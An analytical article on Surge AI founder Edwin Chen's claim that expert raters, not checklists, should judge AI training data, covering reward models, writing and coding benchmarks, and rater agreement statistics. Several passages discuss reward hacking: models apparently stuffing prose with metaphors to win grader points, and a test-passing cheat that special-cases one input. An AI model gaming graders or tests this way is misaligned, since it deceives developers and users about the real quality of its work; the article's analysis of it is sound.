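# Edwin Chen on expert taste versus checklists in AI feedback data

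## What Edwin Chen argues and how Surge AI chooses raters

Edwin Chen is the founder and chief executive of Surge AI, which supplies developers of large AI models with data from human workers. He studied mathematics, computer science and linguistics at MIT, worked on recommendation and content moderation at Twitter, Google and Facebook for most of a decade, and started Surge in 2020. Contrary Research, the research arm of an investment firm, says Surge's clients have included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, and puts the company's 2024 revenue at $1.2 billion.

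In interviews and essays, Chen argues that AI models learn what is good only from people who can recognise it, and that a checklist cannot replace those people. He would profit if developers believed this. According to Contrary Research, he owns 75% of Surge, which sells expert judgment at 1.5 to 10 times its competitors' prices.

### How feedback data trains a model

A language model first learns from an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. It can then continue a text in many styles, good and bad, but has no settled tendency to give useful answers. Developers therefore train it further using feedback data, which consists of the examples, comparisons, scores and comments that paid raters produce. In a December 2025 interview on Lenny's Podcast, *The $1B AI company training ChatGPT, Claude & Gemini*, Chen described these training methods in the order the industry adopted them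 and compared each to a way people learn.

The oldest method is supervised fine-tuning. A rater writes a good answer to a prompt, and training adjusts the model to make that answer more likely. Chen compares this to copying a master. The method needs a rater who can write an expert answer, and because the training data contains only good answers, it doesn't show why a slightly worse one is worse.

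Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, supplies that contrast. Raters see two or more answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Chen's analogy is a student who writes 55 essays and hears from somebody which one they liked most. A model in training produces far more trial answers than people could ever read, so developers use the raters' choices to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts what the raters would have picked. In the usual design the reward model gives every answer a score r, and training fits the scores so that

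P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two answers have equal scores, raters should be equally likely to choose either. If answer A scores one point higher, they should choose it about 73% of the time, and if it scores two points higher, about 88%. Training then reinforces whatever the reward model scores highly in the language model's output. The formula has no term for quality, so if the raters tended to pick the longer answer, the reward model will give longer answers higher scores.

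Training a model with rubrics and verifiers is like giving a student a grade and detailed comments on what went wrong. A rubric is a written list of criteria that a person or model uses to score an answer. A checklist is the simplest kind, with yes-or-no items. A verifier is an automatic check, such as a unit test for code. The newest method puts the model in a simulated workplace with email, documents and software tools, where the reward might depend on whether one spreadsheet cell holds the correct profit figure.

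Chen does not think the newer methods make the older ones obsolete. He told the podcast that nobody becomes a great writer by memorising grammar rules. Writers read, practise, hear from teachers and the people who buy their books, and develop taste by reading both masterpieces and terrible writing. Graded feedback has a place in this, and Surge itself sells rubrics. Chen objects to using a short checklist in place of everything else.

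### The poem about the moon

When the podcast's host asked what high-quality data takes, Chen gave the example of a developer who wants a model to write an eight-line poem about the moon and has to decide which attempts to reward. He said that someone who hasn't thought hard about quality will check whether the text is a poem, has eight lines and contains the word "moon", and will count it as a good poem if it passes.

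Eight lines of greeting-card verse would get full marks on this checklist, and so would a masterpiece, so a model trained against it gets no reward for moving from the first towards the second. Chen wants poetry fit for a Nobel Prize. He asks whether the poem is unique and full of subtle imagery, whether it surprises and moves the reader, and whether it teaches something about the nature of moonlight and makes one think. A good answer might be a haiku about moonlight on water, or it might use internal rhyme and metre. He said there are "a thousand ways" to write the poem, and that each gives a different insight into language and imagery.

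Chen argues that because this kind of quality is subjective and hard to measure, a data company has to build technology to find the people who can produce and recognise it. He said some AI developers "robotically check off" the instructions, while those with more taste attend to implicit qualities, which he thinks makes their models better.

The example has two weaknesses. A haiku in English normally has three lines, so Chen's own sample of a good answer fails the request for eight. A user could fairly complain, and a grader using the three crude boxes would have caught the problem. Chen's better questions also form a list that could be printed on a form, though answering them takes judgment that the three boxes don't require. The poem shows that three formal checks are too few, but not whether a capable grader with a longer list of demanding questions would also fall short. Much of the dispute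 about rubrics depends on the answer.

### Three claims in one argument

Chen treats three independent claims as one: that no short list of criteria fully captures quality, that some people recognise quality better than others, and that a model learns the standard of whoever judges its answers.

Chen's conclusion that developers need a continuing supply of expert raters depends on two claims, that no checklist fully captures quality and that few people can judge quality without one. If nearly everyone could recognize a good poem, developers could ask anyone to rate poems, even if no checklist was adequate. And if experts could write down what they see and others miss, a few of them could write a rubric once, and cheap raters or an autograder (a model that scores other models' answers) could apply it from then on.

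Both points would matter much less if training didn't pass the raters' standard on to the model. It probably does, because in RLHF the reward model learns what counts as better from the raters' choices. But the language model was already trained on a great deal of text, including fine poems, before raters saw its output, so their standard strongly influences its writing but may not limit how good it can get.

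Chen also uses "taste" to mean both skill in telling better from worse and a preference among things that are all good. In web design, for example, he grants that one person prefers minimalism and another 3D animation, and he treats that kind of choice as the developer's to make. Testing can identify skilled raters, but not which of two reasonable preferences a model should have.

### From spam labels to taste

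In *Surge*, the founding post of November 2020, Chen recalled waiting three months for an outside company to label 10,000 rows of text, only to find that half of the labels were "complete spam". He promised customers "an elite workforce you can trust" and argued that complex problems such as hate speech and misinformation need skilled, motivated people. *The Anti-Silicon Valley Playbook*, a summary of an interview from July 2025 in the newsletter Product Tapas, describes another episode from the same period. At Twitter, Chen waited a month while two people hired through Craigslist labelled tweets in a spreadsheet, but he could not use the result because they did not understand the slang or the hashtags.

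In July 2022, Chen published an example from a public dataset. *GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020) is a Google Research collection of 58,000 Reddit comments that human raters labeled with 27 emotions or "neutral". When Surge tried to train a model on the data, the model did badly. Chen's team then drew 1,000 comments at random and asked Surge's own raters whether the recorded emotion was reasonably accurate. Surge reported strong errors in 308. Google's raters had labeled "hell yeah my brother" as annoyance, "These 2 are repulsive little kids" as approval, and a sarcastic remark about cold McDonald's as love.

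Chen blamed two features of Google's method. First, the raters saw each comment without the forum it came from or the post it answered. He quoted a comment that someone's "traps" hide the sun, which makes sense once the reader knows that it comes from a bodybuilding forum and refers to an upper-back muscle. Second, the raters were all native English speakers from India, although Reddit is full of American slang, politics and running jokes. For its own relabelling, Surge recruited native speakers of American English who were also heavy Reddit users, tested them on sarcasm, idiom and memes, and rechecked the comments where a model's prediction differed from the human label.

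A random sample of 1,000 gives a sampling error of only about three percentage points either way. What counts as a labeling error is less certain, because the emotion in a one-line comment is often open to dispute, and Surge gave no figure for how often its own raters disagreed with one another. Demszky and colleagues wrote in their abstract that they had demonstrated the high quality of the labels. *Google Emotions*, a worked example of how to search the same data for bad labels, puts the number of raters at 82, with at least three meant to check each comment, and credits the project with "a genuine effort". But the dataset's documentation supports Chen on the raters' background. Hugging Face's *GoEmotions*, a copy of the dataset's own description, lists the raters all being from India among the factors likely to affect the labels and any model that learns from them.

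The worst examples are hard to defend and are decent evidence that some people recognise the right answer better than others. They are much weaker evidence about checklists, because every label came from a fixed set. The review also did not separate its two causes. An American Reddit user who saw the bodybuilding comment without context might have been just as confused.

Speaking to Diebold (2022) in *5 Q’s for Edwin Chen, CEO of Surge AI*, Chen also drew on the case to say that models which learn from poor data will "mimic the bad data", and that bad labels make the tests meaningless as well. A model that correctly reads "hell yeah my brother" as excitement would be marked wrong. In the same interview, he discussed Surge's work on toxic language, saying that people disagree about what is toxic and that a good dataset should capture the range of their views. This fits poorly with the idea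 that experts perceive one high standard, and is closer to what he later said about web design.

By 2025 his examples had moved from labels with a right answer to work without one. The notes to a podcast from that September, Weights & Biases' *The startup powering the data behind AGI*, list a segment called "What makes a great poem? Not checkboxes", and the moon poem followed in December. He made the argument most recently in June 2026, to the technology publication Every (2026). Some models tested on Surge's writing benchmark, Hemingway-bench, had put a metaphor in every sentence. Chen suspects reward hacking, in which a model raises its measured score without doing what the score was meant to measure. He guesses that somewhere the model earned a point each time it was "being literary". He said people had measured the complexity of the prose or the number of metaphors when they should have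 measured taste.

In the same answer, Chen also blamed LM Arena, a public leaderboard where anyone can vote for the better of two responses. Chen says that voters spend two seconds on it and fall for the flashy metaphor. These votes are holistic judgments made without a list of criteria, so dropping the checklist is clearly not enough for Chen, who also wants the person judging to be capable and to read carefully.

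### What a degree leaves open

This raises the question of how to identify capable raters. According to Contrary Research, Surge employs doctors, lawyers, Harvard professors and winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. But the venture-capital podcast 20VC interviewed Chen in July 2025, and its episode page lists a segment titled "Why Most PhDs Are Useless in AI Training" (20VC, 2025).

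The show wrote the title. In the interview, as quoted by Product Tapas, Chen was speaking of computer science degrees in general. He said that he went to MIT and still thinks half of the people who graduate in the subject "can't even code", which is an impression rather than a measurement. The 20VC newsletter (2025) shows that he was criticizing rival data companies. Chen says they hire anybody with a doctorate in computer science, pass them along to AI developers, and have no algorithms to measure the quality of their work. Buteau, in *Lessons from Edwin Chen of Surge AI*, paraphrases the point more mildly, saying that a doctorate doesn't prove that a person will write good training examples or good tests for a given job. "Useless" overstates Chen's position, which is that a degree is insufficient. Surge still records a rater's background as one signal among others.

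Chen asks for more than a degree. He wants raters to be skilled at the specific task, which sometimes falls outside any academic field. The Reddit users of 2022, for example, had the right expertise for labelling Reddit, though no degree certifies it. He also asks for creative judgment and effort. The evaluators he described on Lenny's Podcast check a model's code and physics equations before they give an opinion. Raters must also do the work themselves. Product Tapas reports Chen's complaint that well-qualified people sell their accounts to workers abroad or submit text from a language model. Checking credentials doesn't prevent this, because the people who cheat may have genuine ones.

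### How Surge filters and ranks its raters

Surge AI chooses raters by observing their work. It recruits through a subsidiary, Data Annotation, and Contrary Research reports that applicants must first pass tests that mimic the labelling they would do on the job. Chen says Surge then collects "thousands of signals" about each rater, including background and expertise, keystrokes, the speed of answers, reviews of the work and performance on earlier tasks. Contrary Research reports that Surge also uses hidden quizzes. Checking whether several raters agree is cheaper and more common, but Chen considers agreement a flawed measure for work as complex as poetry.

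He compares the use of these signals to Google Search, which has to keep out the worst pages, such as spam and pages that do not load. It also has to find the best page for a particular query, and keeping out spam does little to identify that page. Surge likewise starts by removing the worst raters. Long, polished text that appears with hardly a keystroke would be an obvious warning. Chen told Diebold that quality control is often adversarial, like fighting email spam, which means cheats adapt and the filter has to keep changing.

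Surge then looks for the best raters for each task. A person may be good at poetry but ordinary at essays or technical documentation, so Surge needs a separate estimate for each kind of work. It feeds the signals into machine-learning systems that predict who will do well at what, as Google does with pages. Chen contrasts someone who writes high-school verse that meets every explicit instruction with someone whose poem stirs an emotion.

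Finally, Surge trains its own models on what its raters write and checks whether the models improve. This is the most persuasive step, because it measures what the data is for, and an impressive CV cannot help a rater pass it. It works best where answers are right or wrong. Surge can measure improvement in arithmetic by counting correct answers, but somebody has to read a model's poems to judge whether they have improved. Chen says Surge prefers to measure progress through evaluation by expert raters, which makes the check circular for poetry, because it relies on raters' taste to determine which raters have taste. Established writers from outside the company could solve this problem. Data on keystrokes and speed could not, because it can expose cheating but shows almost nothing about whether a poem is good. Such data is also a proxy, and Chen is scathing about developers' reliance on proxies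 such as clicks and likes.

Outsiders cannot check how well this works. Chen names a few of the signals but none of their weights, and it is not known how many good raters the filter removes. Contrary Research reports that Surge has attributed its secrecy to clients who demand confidentiality, and in 2025 Chen said the company was too busy to discuss its work externally. Neither reason bears on whether the signals pick out the right people. Chen's own comparison suggests a better defence, since spammers would study a published spam filter. Even so, Surge could keep the signals private and let independent researchers compare its raters' work, blind, with that of other people.

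Chen points instead to his customers, who in the early years were researchers buying on word of mouth because they could see the difference in the data. According to Contrary Research, Google's contract later grew to more than $100 million a year. But Cohere, an early client that saw "big lifts" from Surge's data, moved the work in-house in 2023, and OpenAI dropped Surge in 2025 while keeping two of its rivals.

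The size of the workforce raises a separate doubt about whether Surge's raters are elite. Contrary Research puts it at more than a million gig workers in 50 countries, some specialised and some not, with advertised pay of $25 to $50 an hour for general work and $75 to $150 for specialists in fields such as law and medicine. A million people are not an elite in any ordinary sense, and Product Tapas reports Chen as saying that the most advanced models need data from the top 1–2% of human experts. The closest he comes to a reply is again the comparison with search. A search engine indexes a vast number of pages to show a few, and a large pool is an advantage to anyone who can rank it. "Elite" would then describe the people who receive a given task, and the best 1% of a million would still be 10,000 raters. That answer is reasonable if Surge ranks its raters well, but nobody outside the company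 can inspect the ranking.

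## Judging prose: professional writers, automatic graders and quick votes

In February 2026, Surge AI put Chen's argument into practice by launching Hemingway-bench, a public ranking of language models by how well they write. It introduced the ranking with the moon poem and its three crude checks, and offered professional writers as the alternative way to judge writing.

### How Hemingway-bench works

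The judges are creative writers from Surge's platform, including screenwriters, poets, speechwriters and copyeditors. Surge picked people with strong scores for both writing and evaluating writing, based on hundreds of completed tasks. Any faults in the company's private system for ranking raters therefore carry over to the benchmark.

Some prompts resemble everyday requests, such as those from a parent who wants a bedtime story, a product manager drafting a complex document or a tenant emailing the landlord. Others are harder and test control of style, consistency over a long text or obedience to unusual constraints. One of these asks for writing in the style of 1950s Beat poetry. A judge reads two models' answers to the same prompt without knowing which model wrote which. Surge collected more than 5,000 of these comparisons.

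The judges gave each answer an overall score for holistic quality. They also scored eight specific qualities: implicit intent (what the user wanted but didn't spell out), creativity, writing quality, truthfulness, coherence, instruction following, verbosity and humour. Most of these would fit on any rubric, so Hemingway-bench keeps a list of criteria and adds expert readers.

The design could help settle whether a capable grader with a good list would still miss something. How often the eight scores failed to predict the overall verdict would be a rough measure of how much the writers see that the list leaves out. Surge's write-up doesn't report this, or how often two judges of the same pair agreed.

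When Surge AI launched *Hemingway-bench*, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 took the first three places. By August 2026 the benchmark ranked 35 models. Claude Fable 5 led with 1,118 points, followed by Gemini 3.6 Flash with 1,075 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 1,069, and Amazon's Nova 2 Pro came last with 754. Surge AI's *Leaderboards* page labels the scores as Elo ratings, which are used in chess and convert a gap in points into a chance of winning, much as a reward model does. On the usual Elo scale, judges should prefer Claude Fable 5 to Gemini 3.6 Flash about 56% of the time and to Nova 2 Pro about 89%. The models in second to ninth place have overlapping margins of error, so their order is uncertain.

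### The Rita Mae Brown story

Surge's main example of a bad grader is EQ-Bench, a family of tests judged by a language model. In its creative writing test, each model answers 32 prompts three times, and the grading combines rubric scores with head-to-head comparisons, according to LLM Stats' *Creative Writing v3*. Surge says the autograder runs on Anthropic's Claude 3.7.

One Hemingway-bench user asked for a short story about going from high school to college in the style of the American novelist Rita Mae Brown. Kimi K2 Instruct, a Chinese model that Surge says ranked second on EQ-Bench at the time, began its story by comparing time to "a hound circling a tree, nose to bark, tail to the past". The story's next paragraph describes the narrator's mother wringing a dish towel as if it owed her money and wearing a housecoat whose roses have faded to the colour of old guilt.

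Surge's judge counted four metaphors in the first five sentences and called the effect "excessive to the point of parody". The judge also complained that the metaphors make the story hard to follow, and that the last paragraph combines several into something close to gibberish. Another complaint was that the story continues for years after college, until the narrator has a law degree, two novels and an ex-wife, and ends with advice to the young. The judge credited the story with Brown's Southern voice and feminist commentary, but preferred the version by Gemini 3 Flash, which stays on campus and offers the life lessons the judge expects from Brown. Surge says several judges were unanimous.

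The EQ-Bench autograder chose Kimi's story over Gemini's. It compared them on nine criteria and marked the strength of each preference with plus signs. Kimi's story won on seven, including originality, coherence, instruction following and avoiding clichés. Gemini's won on "Avoids Verbosity" and "Avoids Poetic Overload". The plus signs add up to 28 for Kimi and 3 for Gemini.

Chen had this sort of story in mind when he complained to Every about a metaphor in every sentence and blamed reward hacking, though he named no story. Judging by the nine scores, the fault seems somewhat different. The rubric had an item for overwriting, on which the autograder agreed with the human judge, but the other seven items outweighed it. On at least two of those, coherence and instruction following, a careful reader using the same list would probably have marked Kimi's story down, because it is muddled and wanders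 off the subject. Better weights would have helped a little, but much less than a better reader. This supports Chen's view of who should judge more than his view of checklists.

Showing that reward hacking happened in training would require evidence not only that a grader can be fooled, but also that Kimi's developers rewarded the model with a similar score and that the metaphors became more common as the score rose. Chen presents his account as what he thinks happened.

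In the same interview he gave a second example, which weakens his argument. He said that a clearly AI-generated story had recently won what he thought was the Commonwealth Prize, and that it too had a metaphor in every sentence. Gwern's *‘AI mode collapse’ directory* lists an article that calls AI authorship of a prize-winning story in the magazine *Granta* very likely. Literary prizes are among the closest things we have to holistic judgment by people with taste. If Chen is right about the story, such people made the same error as the autograder.

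### What the 43% figure can bear

Surge reports that EQ-Bench's scoring agreed with expert writers "as little as 43% of the time". Choosing between two answers at random would agree with them half the time. If the true figure is 43%, the autograder slightly favours the answers experts like less, and a developer would match the experts more often by reversing its choices.

Surge gives no sample size. With 100 comparisons, sampling error alone would give a range of about 33% to 53%, and 43% would be clearly below chance only with roughly 200 or more. "As little as" suggests that 43% is the lowest of several results, perhaps for one type of prompt. If either side could declare a tie, chance would be below 50%.

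Another of Surge's examples shows how such a low figure might arise. A mother asked for a text message telling her partner that she was leaving him and the children. Nova 2 Pro wrote a document with headings that promised him plenty of time with the children, although they were staying with him. The judge preferred a plain message from GPT-5.2 Chat. The autograder preferred Nova's, praised its "clear organization, transitions, and varied sentence structure", and gave it a large advantage for "world and atmosphere", a criterion for fiction that measures nothing useful in a break-up text. If Surge applied a story-grading rubric to many such requests, the low agreement is partly due to using the wrong rubric.

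*LitBench*, a dataset for testing graders of creative writing, gives a much higher figure for a closely related judge. It contains pairs of stories from Reddit, with 2,480 pairs held back for testing, and uses readers' votes as the measure of quality. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the models used without special training, matched readers' preferences 73% of the time. Reward models trained on 43,827 other pairs reached 78%. So an autograder can learn a good deal about what a given group of readers enjoys. But Reddit voters are not professional writers, and a grader that predicts their preferences well might still predict professionals' preferences badly.

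EQ-Bench concedes some of this. According to its "About" page, as quoted in Wombatech's *Exploring the Art of AI*, the judge may prefer its own outputs, punishes erotica severely, and probably has other biases of style and content. EQ-Bench doesn't appear to have answered Surge directly.

### Two-second votes

Chen thinks LMArena's public leaderboard, which uses human judges and no rubric, is just as harmful. On Lenny's Podcast he said that developers who chase its rankings are tuning their models for people who buy tabloids at the grocery store, and teaching them "to chase dopamine instead of truth". In a December 2025 post titled "LMArena is a cancer on AI", Surge AI argues that unpaid, anonymous voters skim for two seconds, that nobody removes the careless ones, and that a model can climb the ranking with longer answers, bold headings and emojis. The company says Meta tuned a version of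 Llama 4 Maverick for the leaderboard, and that this model responded to "what time is it?" with bullet points and emojis instead of simply answering.

The most convincing examples have right answers, which the voters could have checked in a minute without any taste. One voter preferred an answer claiming that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, though the round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117. Another chose an answer that misplaced one of Dorothy's lines in *The Wizard of Oz*.

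Surge also reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. It doesn't say how it chose the votes or who reviewed them. Taken at face value, the figure means the voters agreed with Surge about as often as coin tosses would. The more serious charge is that voters share a liking for length and formatting, because that would skew a leaderboard however many votes it collected, while careless votes in both directions cancel out over many thousands of comparisons.

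LMArena doesn't seem to have replied to Chen or Surge. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena answered a different critique, explained why it shows users the best models more often, and said it stood by the platform's integrity. Surge's post mentions that LMArena's leaders describe corrections for voters' preference for emojis and longer answers, but dismisses these corrections as alchemy. Surge is not neutral, since in May 2026 it launched a competing leaderboard, Antidote, on which doctors, lawyers and engineers grade the answers.

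Side-by-side comparison may itself encourage shallow judging. *The Comparative Trap* (2025) found that language models acting as judges favour wordy, authoritative answers more strongly when they compare two answers than when they score each alone. This may not hold for people, but Hemingway-bench uses the same side-by-side format and relies on its judges' patience to prevent shallow judging.

Surge's experts agreed with EQ-Bench in as few as 43% of cases and with LMArena's voters in 48%. Readers need to know how often the experts agree with one another to interpret either number, since no outside judge can agree with all of them when they disagree among themselves.

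### What it means when raters disagree

Chen distrusts inter-annotator agreement, the usual measure of data quality, which is the rate at which different raters give the same label. The notes to his podcast with Weights & Biases apply this criticism to mathematics as well as poetry.

Two raters apply a checklist to 100 poems. Each passes 95, and they give the same verdict on 98. Because nearly everything passes, they would often agree by luck. The standard correction is Cohen's kappa:

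κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, so kappa is (0.98 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.79. Most researchers would call that good. The same raters then pick the better poem in each of 100 pairs. Each picks the left-hand poem half the time, and they agree on 60 pairs. Chance agreement is now 0.5, so kappa is (0.60 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.20, which looks poor.

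Yet the checklist doesn't show which of the 94 poems that both raters passed is the best, so a model that already passes has nothing more to learn from it. The model might still learn from the comparisons. Suppose every pair has a better poem and each rater independently finds it with the same probability p. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so p² + (1 − p)² = 0.60, and p is about 0.72. Developers could get a useful signal by pooling these judgments, since the majority of eleven such raters would be right about 95% of the time.

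The 60% agreement might also be due to chance. Two raters choosing at random would agree on 60 or more of 100 pairs about 3% of the time. Or both raters might slightly prefer longer poems, which would raise their agreement even if neither could judge quality.

A larger panel could separate these cases. A company could split 22 raters at random into two groups of eleven and compare the groups' majority verdicts. If the raters are guessing, the groups will agree on about half of the pairs. If each rater picks the better poem 72% of the time, they will agree on about 90%. Raters who share a preference for longer poems would also pass this test, so the paired poems should match in length and obvious ornament, and established writers from outside the company should judge a sample blind. Low agreement does not prove depth, and a data company that dismisses it has to offer some other check.

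### What trained readers notice

The best independent evidence comes from a group around the computer scientist Tuhin Chakrabarty, and it uses the measure that Chen distrusts. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers from leading American postgraduate creative writing programmes. The writers and three AI models produced passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. The writers and 516 college-educated general readers then judged pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. No writer judged their own work.

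When the models worked from instructions and examples alone, the trained writers strongly preferred the human passages, while the general readers thought the AI passages were better written. Agreement on writing quality (kappa) was 0.41 among the trained writers and 0.08 among the general readers. The trained writers were seeing something in common that the general readers mostly weren't. This is better support for Chen's claim that some people recognise quality than anything Surge has published, and it depends on measuring inter-annotator agreement.

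Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, analysed the reasons readers gave for their choices. Their study has the same design and number of writers as the earlier paper, so it probably shares data with it and shouldn't count as a second confirmation. The 131 lay judges mostly mentioned flow, clarity and ease of reading. The writers, who chose the human passage in 82.7% of cases, discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives, and whether an image or a sentence's construction served the meaning.

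After the researchers trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, the writers reversed their preference and chose the AI passage 62% of the time. In the earlier paper's statistical model, a trained writer had a 58% chance of picking the AI passage for quality, and a general reader had a 70% chance. A leading AI detector had flagged 97% of the first batch of AI passages but flagged only 3% of these. In interviews afterwards, many of the writers said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing.

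The reversal is awkward for Surge because it took no hired raters, preference votes or rubric, and the median cost was $81 per author. The method was copying a master, the oldest on Chen's list, and it used work the masters had already published. Chen can reply that a great novelist's collected works are feedback from someone with taste, and that the model took on the standard of its source. That's true, but it supports using good books as much as using expert raters. The result is also limited because the models date from 2024, the passages were short, and a model tuned to imitate one novelist may not help someone write to a landlord.

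A middle course is to train a reward model on the changes good editors make. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) describes models trained this way, on the assumption that the edited text is better than the draft. The models picked the better text 74% of the time on the paper's own benchmark, and nine professional writers took part in a further check. According to the paper, the improved AI writing is still far below expert quality.

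### Whose taste is it?

A sceptic could still say that professional writers simply like different things. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) examined why studies of AI fiction contradict one another, and found that the results depend heavily on who is reading. In the earlier studies it surveyed, ordinary readers rated AI texts above human ones, in one case above canonical poets such as Shakespeare, while literary experts preferred professional writers. One of the two main types of reader it identified consists largely of lay people, who value rich vocabulary and accessible text. In an informal quiz reported in *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose*, takers split almost evenly between AI prose and passages from Cormac McCarthy and Ursula Le Guin, and 65% preferred the AI to Carl Sagan.

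High agreement among experts doesn't refute the sceptic, because they may have picked up the same fashions from similar training. The 28 writers were between 25 and 35, lived in the United States and had nearly all been through the same kind of programme.

Some of what experts notice is clearly more than fashion, though. Surge describes a story in which a character sits down in a diner booth and later falls out of a chair that was never there. Any reader would accept that as a mistake once somebody pointed it out, and the same goes for a story about starting college that ends with a divorce. A simple experiment would be to show lay readers the expert's reasons and let them choose again. If they change their minds, the expert had seen something they missed, but if they understand the point and still like the flashier version, they just have a different preference, and expertise doesn't justify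 overruling it.

The reasons experts give can be unreliable too. One Hemingway-bench prompt asked for an understated story about a man helping an elderly neighbour look for a cat that may not exist. The judge dismissed the losing version for its stock elements, such as a timid ginger cat and a lonely old lady. The winning version also has an orange cat and an old woman living alone, and characters in both stories search the hydrangeas. The winner may well be the better story, but the judge's stated reasons don't fully explain why.

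In another case the judge may have overruled the customer. A parent wanted a speech to thank school staff who had sent gift cards while the child was in hospital, and wrote that it should "really" show emotion and gratitude. Kimi K2's draft included a wish that the steam from the coffee would fog the staff's glasses as their compassion had blurred the family's fear. The judge found this overdone for a cup of coffee and chose a plainer speech by GPT-5.2 Chat. Plenty of readers would agree with the judge, but the parent, who had no vote, was going to give the speech and had asked for emotion.

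## Judging code and professional work: where written rubrics succeed

Code is a harder case for Chen's argument than poetry or a thank-you speech, because anyone can run a program to see whether it works. That test can rule out many of the bad answers without requiring any taste.

Chen argued on Lenny's Podcast that choosing training data for code still takes plenty of judgment. A developer training a model on web programming has to decide how much to value a page's appearance, the code's efficiency and its correctness. Raters who reward one of these qualities don't automatically reward the others, since an attractive page can load slowly or calculate the wrong price.

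Chen also wants graders to look at how a model reached its answer. A model may fail 50 times and then happen on the right number, or get there by a trick. If the reward depends only on the final answer, that run earns the same reward as one in which the model worked the problem out, so training also reinforces the failed attempts and the trick. He said developers sometimes want a model to get the answer in one go and sometimes want it to reflect on what it has done, and that checking only the final answer can't teach it the difference.

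### Two functions that pass the same tests

A unit test runs a small piece of code on a chosen input and compares the output with the right one. Suppose a programmer needs a function that reports whether a list contains any item twice, and writes three tests. The list [3, 1, 3] should give True, [1, 2, 3] should give False, and an empty list should give False. Both of these functions pass:

```python
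def has_duplicate(items):
    for i in range(len(items)):
        for j in range(len(items)):
            if i != j and items[i] == items[j]:
                return True
    return False

def has_duplicate(items):
    return len(set(items)) < len(items)
```

The tests would catch a mistake such as leaving out "i != j", which would make the first function compare each item with itself and find a duplicate in [1, 2, 3]. But they miss the difference in speed. The first function compares every item with every other, so a list of a million different items takes about a trillion comparisons, or more than a day at ten million a second. The second goes through the list once and finishes in under a second.

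A one-line cheat that returns True only for the exact list [3, 1, 3] would also pass. A fourth test with a new list would expose the cheat, and a timed test would expose the slow function, but somebody has to think of those tests. A reviewer might also object that the project already has a function for this job, and that objection is hard to turn into a test. The fast version isn't always better, either. It crashes on a list of lists because Python can't put a list into a set.

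### Code that passes its tests and fails review

On 8 October 2026, Surge AI launched sudo L7, a benchmark that tests whether coding agents (models that carry out programming jobs on their own) can go beyond correct code and show the judgment of a staff engineer, a senior technical rank. In November, Nick Heiner of Surge reported that every Claude model in the comparison beat every GPT model, with even the smallest Claude ahead of the biggest GPT. This ranking can't settle the dispute about rubrics, because it doesn't show whether engineers gave overall verdicts or a grader worked through a list.

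Another data company, Snorkel AI, measures the two standards separately. Its *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026), built with researchers from Princeton and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, consists of 100 tasks taken from real changes to 12 software projects. The company's leaderboard, *Software Engineering*, lists a "basic solve rate" for each agent, which is the share of runs that pass every test. It also lists a "tasteful solve rate", which counts only runs that also satisfy a rubric, avoid bloat, follow the project's own practices and compare well with an expert's solution.

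GPT-5.4 has a basic rate of 41.1% and a tasteful rate of 16.8%. Gemini 3.7 Flash has 44.2% and 14.7%. About three in five of the GPT-5.4 runs that passed every test failed on quality, as did about two in three of Gemini's. The drop from the basic rate to the tasteful rate is much too large to be luck. Gemini has the higher basic rate and GPT-5.4 the higher tasteful rate, but the percentages look like counts out of 95 runs, which would make these gaps only three runs and two runs.

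Four models tie for the highest tasteful rate, 34.7%, in Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved*. Three are Claude models and the fourth is GPT-5.6 Sol, so Claude's clean sweep in Surge's results doesn't extend to every test of engineering judgment.

In *CodeTaste*, Thillen, Mündler and colleagues tested coding agents on 100 large refactorings, which are changes that improve the structure of code without altering what it does. They checked that the code still passed its tests and that the agent had made the same structural changes as the human developers. Agents did reasonably well with detailed instructions. When GPT-5.2 was told only which area of the code needed improvement, its changes matched the developers' 7.9% of the time, and adding a separate planning stage raised this to 15.1%.

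Some of the misses may be good refactorings that the humans didn't happen to choose, and newer models may do better. Still, the difference between the two conditions suggests that the scarce skill was deciding what to change, since an agent could do much of the work once a developer had made that decision and written it down.

Evidence also comes from ordinary companies, although it doesn't isolate code that passed its tests. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Fiona Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools raised coding productivity, but human review became a bottleneck after firms adopted agents. Reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

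### Experts who write the list

Maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a software project, may be able to write down what tests miss. *Introducing FrontierCode*, from the coding company Cognition, describes a benchmark the company made with the maintainers of 36 well-known open-source projects. Each maintainer spent more than 40 hours per task turning their judgment of what they would accept into concrete criteria.

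In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the score is a weighted total of the rubric items, but some of these criteria are "blocking", and a solution that fails one gets zero. This avoids a fault of the autograder that preferred the overwritten Rita Mae Brown story, where seven favourable items outweighed the complaint about its style. With a blocking criterion for security, tidy variable names can't make up for a security hole, just as they wouldn't for a maintainer.

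Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8% on the October 2026 version, so the rubric is hard enough to leave even the best models plenty of room to improve. These scores don't show whether it captures the maintainers' judgment. The best check would be to show maintainers new solutions without their scores and see whether they accept the ones that score well on the rubric. Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, so it has an interest in how people measure such products.

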